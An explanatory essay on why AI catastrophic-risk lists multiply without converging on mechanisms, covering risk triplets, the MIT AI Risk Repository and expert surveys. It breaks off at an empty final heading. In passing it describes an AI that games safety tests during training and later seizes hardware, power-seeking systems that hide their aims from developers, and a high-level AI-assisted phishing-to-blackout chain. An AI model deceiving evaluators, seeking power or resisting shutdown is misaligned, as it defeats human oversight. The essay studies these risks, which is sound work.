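# Why lists of catastrophic AI risks grow longer instead of converging on mechanisms

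## Risk lists and threat models: what each one says

A risk list is a published set of named ways in which artificial intelligence (AI) might do harm. Researchers, companies and governments have all written them. Each named item is an entry, and two entries may describe the same risk under different names. If the entries are arranged by a stated principle, such as the type of harm or the type of cause, the list is also a taxonomy. Not all lists are taxonomies. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) mentions one from 2019 that is extensive but has no structure.

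A threat model spells out how one particular harm would come about: who acts, what happens at each step, which conditions must hold and which barriers must fail. Risk lists and threat models both deal with catastrophic risks, which Koessler and Schuett loosely define as risks of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order.

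Lists of AI risks have multiplied. It is hard to tell whether the people writing them are also coming to agree on how the damage would happen, because writers use the same word for different steps in a chain of events.

### Hazard, event and harm

Confusion over words is an old problem in the study of risk. When the Society for Risk Analysis was new, it set up a committee to define "risk". After four years, the committee gave up and suggested that each author define the word for himself. The engineer Stanley Kaplan told this story in a talk, *The Words of Risk Analysis* (1997). He half-jokingly attributed half of the world's problems to people using the same words with different meanings, and the other half to people using different words with the same meaning.

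"Cyberattack", a fixture of AI risk lists, is a case of the first theorem. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, separates three things that the word tends to run together:

- The hazard, a potential source of harm, is a model with the capability to attack computer systems.
- The event, a change in circumstances, is an actual attack.
- The consequence is what follows from the attack, such as crippled infrastructure or broken supply chains.

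Harm is the damage to people, property or institutions at the end of the causal chain. A capability can exist without causing harm, since the skill that lets a model break into a network also helps a defender find the weak spots before an attacker does.

How people respond to the entry depends on which meaning they give it. A reader who takes "cyberattack" as a hazard will test models for hacking skill, one who takes it as an event will count attacks, and one who takes it as a harm will count days without electricity. Any of these measures can change without the others. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) states that capabilities are sources of risk, not risks themselves, so a capability score can inform a risk estimate but cannot replace one.

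### Risk as a set of triplets

The standard way of tying these pieces together comes from nuclear engineering. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, start from the difference between hazard and risk. The ocean is a hazard. Crossing it in a rowboat is a great risk, and crossing it on the liner Queen Elizabeth is a small one, because the ship is a safeguard. To analyse a risk is then to answer three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? Each answer to all three is a triplet, and the risk is the whole set of them:

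$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \dots, N$$

Here $s_i$ is a scenario, $p_i$ its probability and $x_i$ a measure of the damage. Kaplan and Garrick refuse to reduce risk to probability times consequence. Under that formula, a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths equals one certain death, but few people would treat the two as the same.

Two details of the definition matter for AI. One is that each scenario is a category of scenarios. "Pipe break" covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each with slightly different damage, and the analyst decides how finely to divide them. $N$ therefore depends partly on the analyst's choice, and a list can double in length without anyone discovering a new danger. Kaplan and Garrick do ask that the categories exclude one another, so that no event appears twice.

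Kaplan and Garrick also address scenarios nobody has thought of. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a large American analysis of nuclear accidents published in 1975, had objected that the true list of scenarios is infinite and any written list is finite, so the danger might lie in what the analysts had missed. Kaplan and Garrick accept this point but reject the conclusion that nobody should build reactors, because whatever people do instead also has unlisted scenarios. They add one more category, $s_{N+1}$, labelled "other", which makes the list logically complete and turns an open-ended worry into the question of what probability to assign to that category.

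No scenario in the "other" category has happened yet, or the analysts would have listed it by name. This is evidence about how probable the category is, and Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how strong that evidence is. If unlisted accidents occur at random at a steady rate of $\varphi$ per year, the chance of seeing none in $T$ years is $e^{-\varphi T}$. At a rate of one per hundred years, a thousand years without an accident would have a probability of about 0.00005, so such a record would almost rule out that rate. Three years without one would have a probability of 0.97 and so would rule out very little. The record for advanced AI is much closer to three years than to a thousand, and it is weaker evidence than the arithmetic suggests because developers keep replacing the systems on which they gathered it. The "other" category for AI should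 therefore stay large, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to do, because safeguards can't be designed against a scenario that nobody has described.

### Entries with and without causal structure

By this definition, a risk analysis is a list, and a threat model is one entry that should appear alongside others. Kaplan later added a subscript $c$, for "complete", to the brackets in the formula to stress that the analyst wants all the scenarios, or at least all the important ones. The main distinction is between entries with and without causal structure, not between lists and threat models.

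Causal structure means a mechanism, the steps by which a hazard produces a harm. A scenario is one specific run through such steps. Kaplan describes it as a departure from the plan. The analyst first writes down how things go when all is well, then finds where an initiating event disrupts this, and follows the new path to its end state. Touzet and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a well-formed scenario includes the initiating hazard, the conditions that must already hold, the intermediate events in causal order (including human actions), the places where existing barriers may work or fail, and the final harm. Adding estimates of likelihood and damage produces a quantified risk model.

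"Threat model" is a slightly awkward term here because it comes from computer security, where there is always an attacker. Chin prefers "risk pathway modeling" because some AI risks have no clear attacker. Touzet and colleagues likewise treat threat modelling as the branch of risk modelling that usually involves an adversary. The term is now also used for accidents and slow social changes, and it is useful there as long as readers don't assume that every threat has an attacker.

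Bare entries are useful too, as long as the work doesn't stop there. Koessler and Schuett reviewed risk assessment techniques from other industries for companies trying to build human-level AI. They place taxonomies under risk identification, the stage of finding out what might go wrong. They place causal mapping, in which people draw the causes and consequences of an issue and how they interact, under risk analysis, the stage of understanding what might go wrong. They recommend both, but only taxonomies "strongly", in part because a taxonomy provides material for many of the other techniques.

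### One risk, written both ways

As an entry on a list, a familiar risk might read: "AI-assisted cyberattacks on critical infrastructure." Touzet and colleagues sketch an event tree for a risk of this kind, a diagram that starts from one event and branches at each later success or failure. With the steps filled in a little, one path through such a tree runs as follows:

1. A company releases a model that can write highly convincing phishing messages (messages that trick people into giving away passwords), and its safeguards do not prevent this use.
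2. A criminal group adapts the model for an attack on an electricity supplier.
3. An employee of the supplier falls for a message, and the supplier's security software misses it.
4. The group gets from the office network into the systems that control the power supply.
5. The group disrupts the supply, and the operators fail to contain the damage in time.
6. A large region loses power for days, and people who depend on it are hurt.

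A reader can use a one-line entry on cyberattacks to check whether a company's testing plan or a law covers the subject, and whether two lists share the item. A missing entry can be a serious finding. But the reader cannot usefully disagree with the entry, since almost any evidence about computers and crime is compatible with it.

The chain is much easier to criticise. A security engineer can say that step 4 is wrong for most suppliers because their control systems are separate from their office networks. A criminologist can ask why the group in step 2 would want a blackout when it could demand a ransom instead. The chain also shows that AI is involved mainly in steps 1 to 3. Steps 4 to 6 don't require AI, and better defences there would also help against attackers who don't use it.

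It lends itself to arithmetic as well. Given the release in step 1, the probability of the blackout is the product of five conditional probabilities, each one the chance of a step given all the steps before it:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid 1) = P(2 \mid 1) \times P(3 \mid 1,2) \times \dots \times P(6 \mid 1,\dots,5)$$

If every factor is one half, a figure chosen only for illustration, the result is 1 in 32, or about 3%. If a better model raises step 3 from 0.5 to 0.9, the total rises to 5.6%. If stricter separation of networks cuts step 4 from 0.5 to 0.05, the total falls to 0.3%. Because the inputs are invented, these results are useless as forecasts, but they show which disagreements would change the answer. They also cover only a single attempt. Touzet and colleagues warn against treating repeated attempts as independent, because attackers learn from earlier failures.

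The chain covers only one route, so blocking step 3 would not eliminate the risk. The group might instead buy a password from an insider or exploit a flaw in the supplier's software. The vague entry covers all these routes but doesn't describe any of them.

### Two decades of AI risk lists

The best-known early list, *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), tries to classify everything that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. AI is not its main subject. It groups the risks by outcome. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out in a sudden disaster. In a "crunch", humanity survives but never reaches a more advanced, "posthuman" state. A "shriek" is a posthuman future that realises only a narrow band of what would be desirable, and in a "whimper" a posthuman civilisation slowly loses the things we value. The list has 23 entries,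 from nuclear war to the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. Each of the four groups includes an entry for "something unforeseen", so the list had Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category from the start.

Because Bostrom sorts risks by outcome, he lists the same cause of an AI catastrophe twice. A superintelligence with badly chosen goals appears among the bangs, where it kills everyone, and among the shrieks, where it takes over and carries out those goals. Bostrom briefly describes a mechanism, in which the makers ask the machine to solve a mathematical problem and it converts the solar system into a calculating device, but his classification does not depend on it.

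*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) classifies dangerous AI systems by how they became dangerous rather than by the outcomes. Its grid of eight cells combines two timings, before or after deployment, with four causes: on purpose, by mistake, through the environment, or independently, meaning that the system changed itself. *The AI risk repository* (2024), which describes MIT's large database of such lists, reports using this scheme as the starting point for its own causal taxonomy.

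The word "pathway" slightly overstates what the grid contains. Each cell gives the start of a causal chain, the source of a dangerous property and when it appeared, but the steps from there to an injured person are mostly missing. Yampolskiy calls the paper "essentially a classified list" and concedes that most of the problems fit several cells. The paper also includes remote possibilities, such as a cosmic ray flipping the single bit responsible for a system's friendliness, which Yampolskiy thinks very unlikely but worth addressing because the probability is not zero.

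Large language models brought the subject closer to products people were already using. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company DeepMind, describes 21 risks in six areas: discrimination and toxicity, information hazards, misinformation, malicious uses, human-computer interaction, and a last group for automation, access and the environment. It leaves out risks that depend on superintelligence or on capabilities several years away. Most of the areas are types of harm, but "malicious uses" is defined by intent, and the human-computer interaction group depends on the model being used in conversation.

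Each area has a line headed "Mechanism", and these lines vary a lot in quality. For discrimination, the mechanism is that a model accurately reproduces the unjust tendencies in its training text, a causal claim that researchers can test. For malicious uses, it is that humans intentionally use the model to cause harm, which only repeats the name of the category. The conference version, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), keeps the 21 risks and renames some of the areas. In it, Weidinger and colleagues discuss mechanism and evidence for "observed" risks, treat "anticipated" ones in less detail, and say they expect others to add more risks over time.

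*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) returns to dividing risks by cause, but covers only catastrophes. Its four groups are malicious use, AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs, which it matches respectively to causes that are intentional, environmental or structural, accidental, and internal. These causes are nearly the same as Yampolskiy's four columns, but "environment" has a different meaning. Yampolskiy used it for cosmic rays and an AI received in a signal from space, while Hendrycks and colleagues use it for the competitive pressure that pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems. A reader comparing only the headings would see agreement here, although the mechanisms have almost nothing in common.

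Hendrycks and colleagues also wrote short stories to illustrate their categories, which come close to being threat models. In one, a company trains a system that works out it is in training and learns to behave as the safety tests require. The company deploys it, users come to trust it, supervision loosens, and eventually shutting it down would cost too much. The system secures its hardware and pursues its own goals only after this. Every step up to that point is specific enough to dispute, but the story covers the last step, in which the system harms or kills the people in its way, in one sentence and doesn't explain how the system does it.

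## What the growing count of AI risks measures

The largest collection of AI risk lists is the AI Risk Repository, a public database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It opened in August 2024 with 777 entries and held 1,725 by March 2026. The total depends heavily on how the repository's team fills it. The team admits only documents that propose their own classification, and it keeps entries that repeat one another. The total could therefore keep rising even if every author agreed with every other, so its growth alone is not good evidence that people keep naming new AI risks without settling on a common set.

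### How an entry gets in

For *The AI risk repository*, Peter Slattery and nine colleagues searched an index of academic papers and seven preprint servers in April 2024. They looked for work that combined a term for AI, a term such as "framework" or "taxonomy", and a term such as "risk" or "harm". They also followed citations in both directions and asked experts what the search had missed. These steps produced 17,288 records.

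Two team members then screened titles and abstracts, using software that learns from each decision which records to show next. Their main signal to stop was 50 irrelevant records in a row. They screened 7,945 records and never looked at the other 9,343. With this shortcut, they almost missed one of four papers that they knew the search should find, because it was still several thousand places down the queue. When they switched to a different model, it came up within the first two records.

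The team read 91 documents in full and accepted 43. Since then, experts and visitors to the website have proposed 122 more, and the team has added 31 of them to the repository. Only 21 of the current 74 documents came from the original database search.

A document qualifies for the repository if its main purpose is to propose a framework, taxonomy or other structured classification of AI risks. A paper that only discusses someone else's classification does not qualify, which is sensible if the aim is to find each risk in its original wording. As a result, the number of entries does not reflect agreement among researchers. If most of them adopted one existing taxonomy, the number would stay the same, whereas one researcher who disagreed and proposed a new scheme could add dozens.

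Other rules exclude work not in English and work confined to one sector, place or AI product. After publicly registering its plan, the team also excluded documents that deal with only one category of risk and documents about the sources of risk or the process of assessing it. These two exclusions remove much of the literature in which a threat model would appear. For example, even a careful study of how terrorists might use an AI model to make a pathogen does not qualify, because it concerns only one category of risk.

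Team members copy the risk categories and subcategories from each accepted document in the authors' own words, with descriptions and page numbers. Each category or subcategory becomes an entry, so a document with a category called "privacy risks" and a subcategory for models that leak sensitive information adds two entries. The team also keeps repeats across documents. The April 2025 edition of *The AI risk repository* includes both Weidinger and colleagues' 2021 preprint and their 2022 conference paper, which set out the same 21 risks, along with a third taxonomy that Weidinger published with others in 2023. It also includes both the interim and the later version of the International AI Safety Report, a large review of the science.

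The 1,725 entries include 87 that the team set aside because they did not meet its definition of a risk. That definition follows the Society for Risk Analysis and is broad, covering any possibility that something unfortunate happens in connection with AI. One of the 87, "governance - regulation", came from a list that did not explain how regulation itself was a risk. The repository also does not record how likely or severe each risk is, so plagiarism by a student and an engineered pandemic count the same.

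### Two taxonomies for one set of entries

Slattery and colleagues found that some lists sorted risks by how they arise and others by the kind of danger or damage, and that they could not combine the two kinds. They therefore built a taxonomy of each kind, using best-fit framework synthesis. For each, they started with the most suitable published taxonomy, tried to sort the entries into it, changed it wherever entries did not fit, and repeated this until all the relevant entries fit.

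The causal taxonomy grew out of Yampolskiy's grid. It records whether a human or an AI system causes each risk, whether the outcome is intended, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. Each of the three has an "other" option for unclear or mixed cases. In the 2026 edition of *The AI risk repository*, 42% of the entries attribute the risk to an AI system and 38% to humans, while 62% place it after deployment and 13% before. These are proportions of what people have written. In the 2024 edition the split was 51% AI and 34% human, and the difference is probably due to the documents the team has since added rather than to any change in AI.

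This taxonomy captures little beyond how a causal chain starts. A blackout of the kind that Touzet and colleagues sketch and a scam phone call with a cloned voice both count as human, intentional and post-deployment. That was the most common combination in the April 2025 edition, with 18% of entries.

The team started the domain taxonomy with the six areas in Weidinger and colleagues' conference paper. Many entries did not fit these areas, especially those about AI systems failing or pursuing their own goals, attacks on AI systems, and races between developers. The finished taxonomy has seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. The domains are divided into 24 subdomains, such as "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation".

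The domain taxonomy mixes several kinds of category, although the team describes it as a classification by effects. "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" is a hazard, "environmental harm" is a harm, and "competitive dynamics" is a condition that makes developers more likely to release something unsafe.

### Entries multiply while categories stand still

The team has released four editions:

| Edition | Entries | Risk lists | Subdomains |
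|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 777 | 43 | 23 |
| December 2024 | over 1,000 | 56 | 23 |
| April 2025 | 1,612 | 65 | 24 |
| March 2026 | 1,725 | 74 | 24 |

The December 2024 figures come from *Repository Updates* (2024), a notice from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which maintains the database. The last row gives the totals in the journal article. The project added the documents behind those totals in a December 2025 update.

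Entries more than doubled in under two years, while the number of subdomains grew by one. The first 43 documents contributed an average of 18 entries each, the next 22 contributed 38, and the latest nine about 13. The number of entries depends a lot on how finely an author divides risks, as with Kaplan and Garrick's scenarios. For example, AIR 2024, a taxonomy drawn from government rules and company policies, has more than 300 categories.

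The totals also don't match the project's own announcements. In December 2025 the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) reported nine new documents, including Chin's paper, and about 200 new risk categories, but the two totals differ by only 113. That discrepancy is too large to be rounding. The same notice lists additions of about 770, 300, 600 and 200 categories for the four releases, which sum to 1,870, well over the actual total. The most likely explanation is that the announcements count everything the team extracted in each round, while the totals count what remained after it removed or combined some rows. This is a guess, because the notice doesn't address the gap. The totals are safer for measuring growth.

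The December 2025 update seems to be the latest edition. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's index of its resources still listed it as the latest in August 2026, and in October *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) cited 1,725 risks and 74 frameworks as the current figures. The project's web pages are not all equally up to date. Its *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* page gives more than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks, but in November 2026 its *About Us* page still gave more than 1,600 from more than 65.

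### How soon a category turns up

Researchers who conduct interviews speak of saturation when further interviews stop producing new themes. The same idea can be applied to risk lists with a little arithmetic. Suppose that a share $f$ of all lists covers some category, and that authors write their lists independently. Then the probability that $n$ lists all miss the category is

$$P(\text{missed by } n \text{ lists}) = (1 - f)^n$$

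If a third of lists cover a category, the chance that ten lists all miss it is $(2/3)^{10}$, or less than 2%. If only 3% of lists cover it, the chance that 43 lists all miss it is still $0.97^{43}$, or about 27%.

| Share of lists covering the category | Missed by 10 lists | Missed by 43 lists | Missed by 74 lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.7% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 7% | 48% | 4.4% | 0.5% |
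| 3% | 74% | 27% | 10% |
| 1% | 90% | 65% | 48% |

The 2024 edition of *The AI risk repository* gives the actual share for each subdomain. The highest is 63%, for unfair discrimination, and most of the others are between 20% and 60%. With all 23 shares in the formula, ten lists picked at random would be expected to cover about 21 of the 23 subdomains between them. That fits the table of editions well. The common subjects were there almost from the start, and most later entries repeat them in other words or divide them more finely. The literature as a whole therefore stopped adding many new broad subjects quite early.

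Rare categories can easily be missing from the repository. Only one list in the 2024 edition covered the welfare and rights of AI systems, and without it the repository would probably have started with 22 subdomains instead of 23. By 2026, two of the 74 lists covered the subject. A subject that 1% of authors think of has about an even chance of being absent from the repository today. Such subjects may still matter, because the share of authors who mention a risk does not measure its size. This is the best defence of the lists' growth and a reason to keep collecting them. The next list will probably add nothing, but any category it does add will be one that dozens of earlier authors overlooked.

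The one subdomain added late does not fit the formula. Risks from several AI systems interacting, such as collusion or cascading failures, appear in 7% of the lists in the 2026 edition. At a steady 7%, the chance that none of the first 56 lists would include them is under 2%, yet the scheme had no subdomain for them until April 2025. In that update the team also added *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report on the subject by Hammond and colleagues. Perhaps authors had only just begun to write about these risks, or perhaps earlier authors had touched on them and the team had filed their entries under the closest existing subdomains.

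The lists are also less independent than assumed. Of the 65 documents in the April 2025 edition, 20 are narrative reviews of existing literature and seven are systematic reviews, so at least some of their categories come from earlier work. Several teams appear more than once. When authors copy from one another, ten lists contain less information than ten independent ones, and the chance that they share a blind spot is higher than the table shows.

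### Categories made to fit

The team revised its categories until the entries fitted, so some of the saturation comes from the method.

The objection is correct for the first 43 documents. It is weaker for the 31 added later, because the scheme already existed and new entries could have failed to fit it. The later documents were therefore a real test of the categories, though an undemanding one. The team added 948 entries after the first edition and needed one new subdomain. In the most recent round, the total rose by 113 and the number of entries with a subdomain rose by 97. That is 86%, compared with 87% for all the earlier entries.

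Most risks fit easily into a subdomain because the subdomains are so wide. "Lack of capability or robustness" can cover nearly any malfunction, and "governance failure" nearly any complaint about the law. A single subdomain includes cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, engineered pathogens and other means of mass harm. Two authors with entries in that subdomain agree that somebody might use AI to cause mass harm, but they may describe entirely different ways it would happen.

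The sorting also depends on a few people. The MIT AI Risk Initiative explains that, since the second edition, a single team member has both extracted and classified the entries, bringing unclear cases to the rest of the team. New subdomains appear only if the team creates them, and the project described a revision of the categories as a "stretch goal" for 2025. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether outsiders would sort entries the same way. A better test would be to keep the 24 subdomains fixed, have people with no stake in them sort the entries from a batch of new lists, and count how many entries they assign to an added "other" category.

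Some evidence suggests that the categories work outside the literature they came from. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) describes a website that arranges published risks, reports of real incidents and governance documents under the same 24 subdomains. Incidents are a useful check because no author of a taxonomy chose them. But two of the three researchers wrote the original taxonomy, and the paper warns that the data put each incident in a single domain although many belong in several.

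Outsiders have adopted the scheme too. In a testimonial published by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the head of AI at Credo AI, an AI governance company, credits the repository as a starting point for the company's own risk taxonomy. As more companies do this, lists will look more alike. That will make them easier to compare, but it is weak evidence that the categories are right, because the companies will have started from the same categories instead of reaching them independently.

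### How much two lists have in common

Individual lists cover only part of the subject, though the literature as a whole may cover all of it. In the 2026 edition of *The AI risk repository*, the average list covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, with a range of 1 to 20. In 2024 the average was about 7 of 23. Coverage has stayed at roughly a third, even though 31 of the 74 lists were added since then. If authors were converging on a common set of categories, the average should be rising.

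The shares from 2024 also allow a rough measure of agreement between lists. For two lists picked at random, the expected number of subdomains in common is the sum of the squared shares:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{23} f_i^2 \approx 3.1$$

Each list covers seven or eight subdomains, and two lists have about three in common. If the subdomains had been picked at random, two lists of that length would share 2.6 on average. One author's list is therefore little help in predicting what another's will include. Slattery told MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy that the diversity across the frameworks was unexpected.

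The lists overlap little partly because they cover different kinds of AI. A list about robots, for example, has no reason to cover toxic text. The repository mixes lists about language models, AI assistants, machine learning in general and human-level AI, so a low overlap doesn't prove that the authors disagree. But 27 of the 74 documents do not define what kind of AI they are about, so a narrow scope can hardly explain their omissions.

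According to the April 2025 edition of *The AI risk repository*, only 8 of the 65 AI risk documents it covers define "risk". Six of the eight combine the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences in some form. Of the other two, one defines risk as the impact of uncertainty on objectives, and one multiplies hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Different authors also call the things they list harms, ethical issues, social impacts or concerns. In addition, 25 of the 65 documents do not describe their method in any detail. When two of those lists agree, a reader cannot tell whether they were researched separately or drew on the same papers.

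### One word for several risks, several words for one

Psychologists call the errors that Kaplan's two theorems describe the jingle fallacy, which is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy, which is assuming that two things differ because their names do. Slattery and colleagues find both among AI risks. Their example of jingle is "privacy", which one author uses to mean that a model might leak personal details from its training data, and another to mean that governments might use AI to watch people. An engineer could stop the leaks completely without reducing the surveillance.

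The two fallacies distort comparisons between lists in opposite directions. Jangle inflates the number of entries and makes authors seem further apart than they are. Jingle makes them seem to agree, and counting entries cannot reveal it, because two different risks called "privacy" look like one risk listed twice.

Jangle is easy to produce, as a test by Jaworski and Sutton (2026) in *The AI Risk Observatory* shows. They used a language model to sort passages about AI risk from the annual reports of UK-listed companies into ten fixed categories, such as cybersecurity and workforce impacts. To check whether the categories left anything out, they gave the model 100 of these passages without the categories and had it invent its own labels. It gave usable answers for 96 passages, with 107 different labels in total. Many were near-duplicates, such as "ai_fraud_exposure" and "genai_fraud_risk".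 Jaworski and Sutton merged the labels by hand into eight themes and found no subject missing from the original ten categories.

A single model did all the labelling, so the surplus of names did not come from rival schools of thought or from authors who wanted credit for a new term. Someone who copied its labels word for word into a database would have recorded 107 entries for eight subjects. Human authors writing years apart, for different readers, are unlikely to be more consistent. Much of the repository's growth from 777 entries to 1,725 could therefore be jangle, although nobody has measured how much.

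The test only partly supports the fixed categories. Six of the eight themes correspond to fixed categories, but the other two, data governance and model ethics, have no exact counterpart. Four of the ten fixed categories did not emerge as themes. National security may be missing because under 3% of the 2025 reports mention it. Rarity is a less likely explanation for operational and technical failure. The model found that risk in 24% of the 2025 reports when it was given the fixed categories, but the subject did not emerge as a theme when the model chose its own labels. To some extent, the categories people find when they sort risks are the ones they started with.

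Two sorters can differ widely even when the categories are fixed. Jaworski and Sutton compared the model's choices with a human annotator's on 474 passages from annual reports. For each passage, they divided the number of categories both had chosen by the number either had chosen. The average for the ten risk categories was 0.33, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They attribute much of the gap to the model, which assigned more categories per passage than the human did, often with good reason. Agreement may be harder to reach when sorting the academic literature on AI into 24 categories, because there are more categories to choose from and much of that literature is harder to read than annual reports.

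People can at least settle differences in wording by agreement. Golpayegani and colleagues have built a formal, machine-readable vocabulary for describing AI uses and their risks, based on the European Union's AI Act and on international standards. The work took them through seven successive versions of the Act. A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, has since adopted the vocabulary into a larger one by consensus. The official European standards for applying the Act were still incomplete in 2026, and Golpayegani and colleagues caution that their definitions may not fully match those in the law.

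## Whether researchers agree on how catastrophe would happen

Two researchers can both list "loss of control" while one imagines an AI system that deceives its developers and the other an economy in which people gradually become unnecessary. To find out whether they agree on the mechanism, someone has to ask them what they think would happen or compare their written accounts step by step.

### Five scenarios and "other"

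In August 2020, three researchers sent an online survey to 135 people working on AI safety and governance, most of them at leading organisations in the field. They received 75 replies and published the results the following year. Respondents had to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. They then divided the probability among six options:

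- A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to take over the world.
- Many AI systems, trained by accident to seek influence, turn on people once they are capable enough.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence.
- AI makes a war between humans far worse.
- Somebody deliberately misuses AI.
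- Something else happens.

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios, and 20% for "something else". Few individual respondents, however, considered the scenarios about equally likely. Almost all respondents (96%) gave 10% or less to at least one scenario, and 64% did so for at least three. Yet every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more.

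Depending on the scenario, the average distance between a respondent's answer and the group's mean was 9 to 18 percentage points. If the respondents had split into six equal camps, each certain of a different option, that distance would have been about 28 points. They were less divided than that, but still not close to agreement. Their median confidence in their own answers was also low, at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

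The 20% weight on "something else" is hard to interpret. Some respondents described their scenarios, most of which nobody had publicly written up. But at least a few were variations on the first three options, so part of the 20% may reflect mechanisms already listed. The named scenarios also overlapped, as the researchers acknowledged.

The survey is now mainly of historical interest because it predates ChatGPT and opinions were already changing. Since entering the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the single-system takeover.

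### The DeepMind review

*Clarifying AI X-risk*, a 2022 paper by DeepMind's safety team, compares written threat models instead of polling people. It sorts them by what goes wrong in training and by how this leads to catastrophe.

The team distinguished two technical causes. In specification gaming, training feedback rewards outputs that a competent, well-motivated AI would not choose, and the system learns to produce them. In goal misgeneralisation, the system meets situations unlike its training and competently pursues a goal that nobody intended. The team also distinguished two paths from these causes to catastrophe. A system may seek power because power helps with almost any goal, or many systems that people depend on may interact in harmful ways that nobody can easily stop.

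The ten threat models in the accompanying literature review fall into this grid as follows:

| Cause | Leads to power-seeking | Leads to harmful interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | 1 | 2 |
| Both causes | 5 | 0 |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 2 | 0 |

Eight of the ten threat models end in power-seeking, and five of those share both technical causes. The DeepMind team then looked for a threat model that all its members found plausible, and settled on one with this same combination, the most common among the ten. In this scenario, developers scale up current methods and fine-tune models with human feedback. The resulting system plans towards a goal its designers did not intend, seeks power and hides this from them. Important people fail to understand the warning signs. The team concluded that alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, may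 agree more than their disputes suggest.

This is the best evidence for convergence on a mechanism, and it is more specific than a shared heading. But the team reviewed only popular accounts in which the main source of risk is technical. It excluded those in which people make bad decisions about how to use AI, so the grid leaves out war and misuse, two of the five scenarios in the 2020 survey. The consensus model also explains only why a system would seek power and why nobody would notice, not how the system would get enough power to defeat everyone else.

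Researchers disagreed even about the middle of the chain. One critic argued that catastrophe doesn't require a scheming system, because training on human feedback already rewards outputs that mislead people, and an economy full of such systems could go badly wrong without any of them planning it. This account makes fewer assumptions, so by the critic's argument it should get more probability. A member of the team replied that the account with the fewest assumptions is "doom happens", which helps nobody, and that a detail is worth adding if scenarios that include it account for much of the probability of catastrophe and it suggests a way to intervene. The same researcher guessed that catastrophe from misaligned AI was about twenty times as likely to involve explicit deception as not. Another member of the team later wrote that they still endorsed the consensus model but were unsure whether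 deception of this kind would arise in large language models.

DeepMind has since widened its framing. Kenton, Orr and colleagues (2025) name four areas of severe risk from human-level AI: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Most of the 2022 grid would fit under misalignment.

### What newer surveys asked

The larger surveys of AI researchers usually ask how likely a catastrophe is, but not how it would happen. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in one and regretted it, criticized this in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that at least one survey should find out whether researchers are concerned about existential risk at all. That is reasonable, but the answers are little help in identifying mechanisms. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the probability of catastrophe into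 four components and gives three very different sets of beliefs that all lead to about 20%. In the first, every component is as likely as not. In the second, AI that transforms the economy is inevitable, but people have some chance of controlling and aligning it. In the third, such AI is inevitable and probably uncontrollable, but most likely well aligned.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) came closer to asking about mechanisms. The 111 respondents, about a tenth of those invited, rated statements such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Their answers formed two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an agent that people may be unable to control. The two groups disagree about whether advanced systems will have drives of their own and whether an off switch will work. Overall, 51% expected drives for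 self-preservation and control to emerge, and 35% thought that people could always turn a misbehaving system off. Yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so there was apparently much more agreement that there is something to worry about than on what it is.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts in late 2025 about the 24 subdomains of the MIT repository. The experts answered in three rounds and saw one another's ratings and reasons between rounds. Each chose the three subdomains that concerned them most for the next five years. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared in only 26.8% of the answers, followed by power centralisation at 23.5%. Random choices would have given every subdomain 12.5%, so the top two were chosen about twice as often as chance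 would predict. Saeri and colleagues describe this as "dispersion rather than consensus". They also caution that experts who gave a risk the same severity may have pictured different causal pathways.

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed its attendees, a narrower group, and got clearer answers. Of 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields, 43 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing takeover by misaligned AI, although those who expected human-level AI soon leaned towards spending more. The organisers asked where extra effort would help, so a respondent could consider misaligned AI the most likely route to catastrophe and still prefer to fund work on a neglected one.

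These surveys show that experts as a whole do not agree on a single mechanism. Whether their answers have converged since 2020 can't be measured directly, because none of the surveys repeats that year's exercise of dividing the probability of a catastrophe among scenarios.

### One chain of six premises

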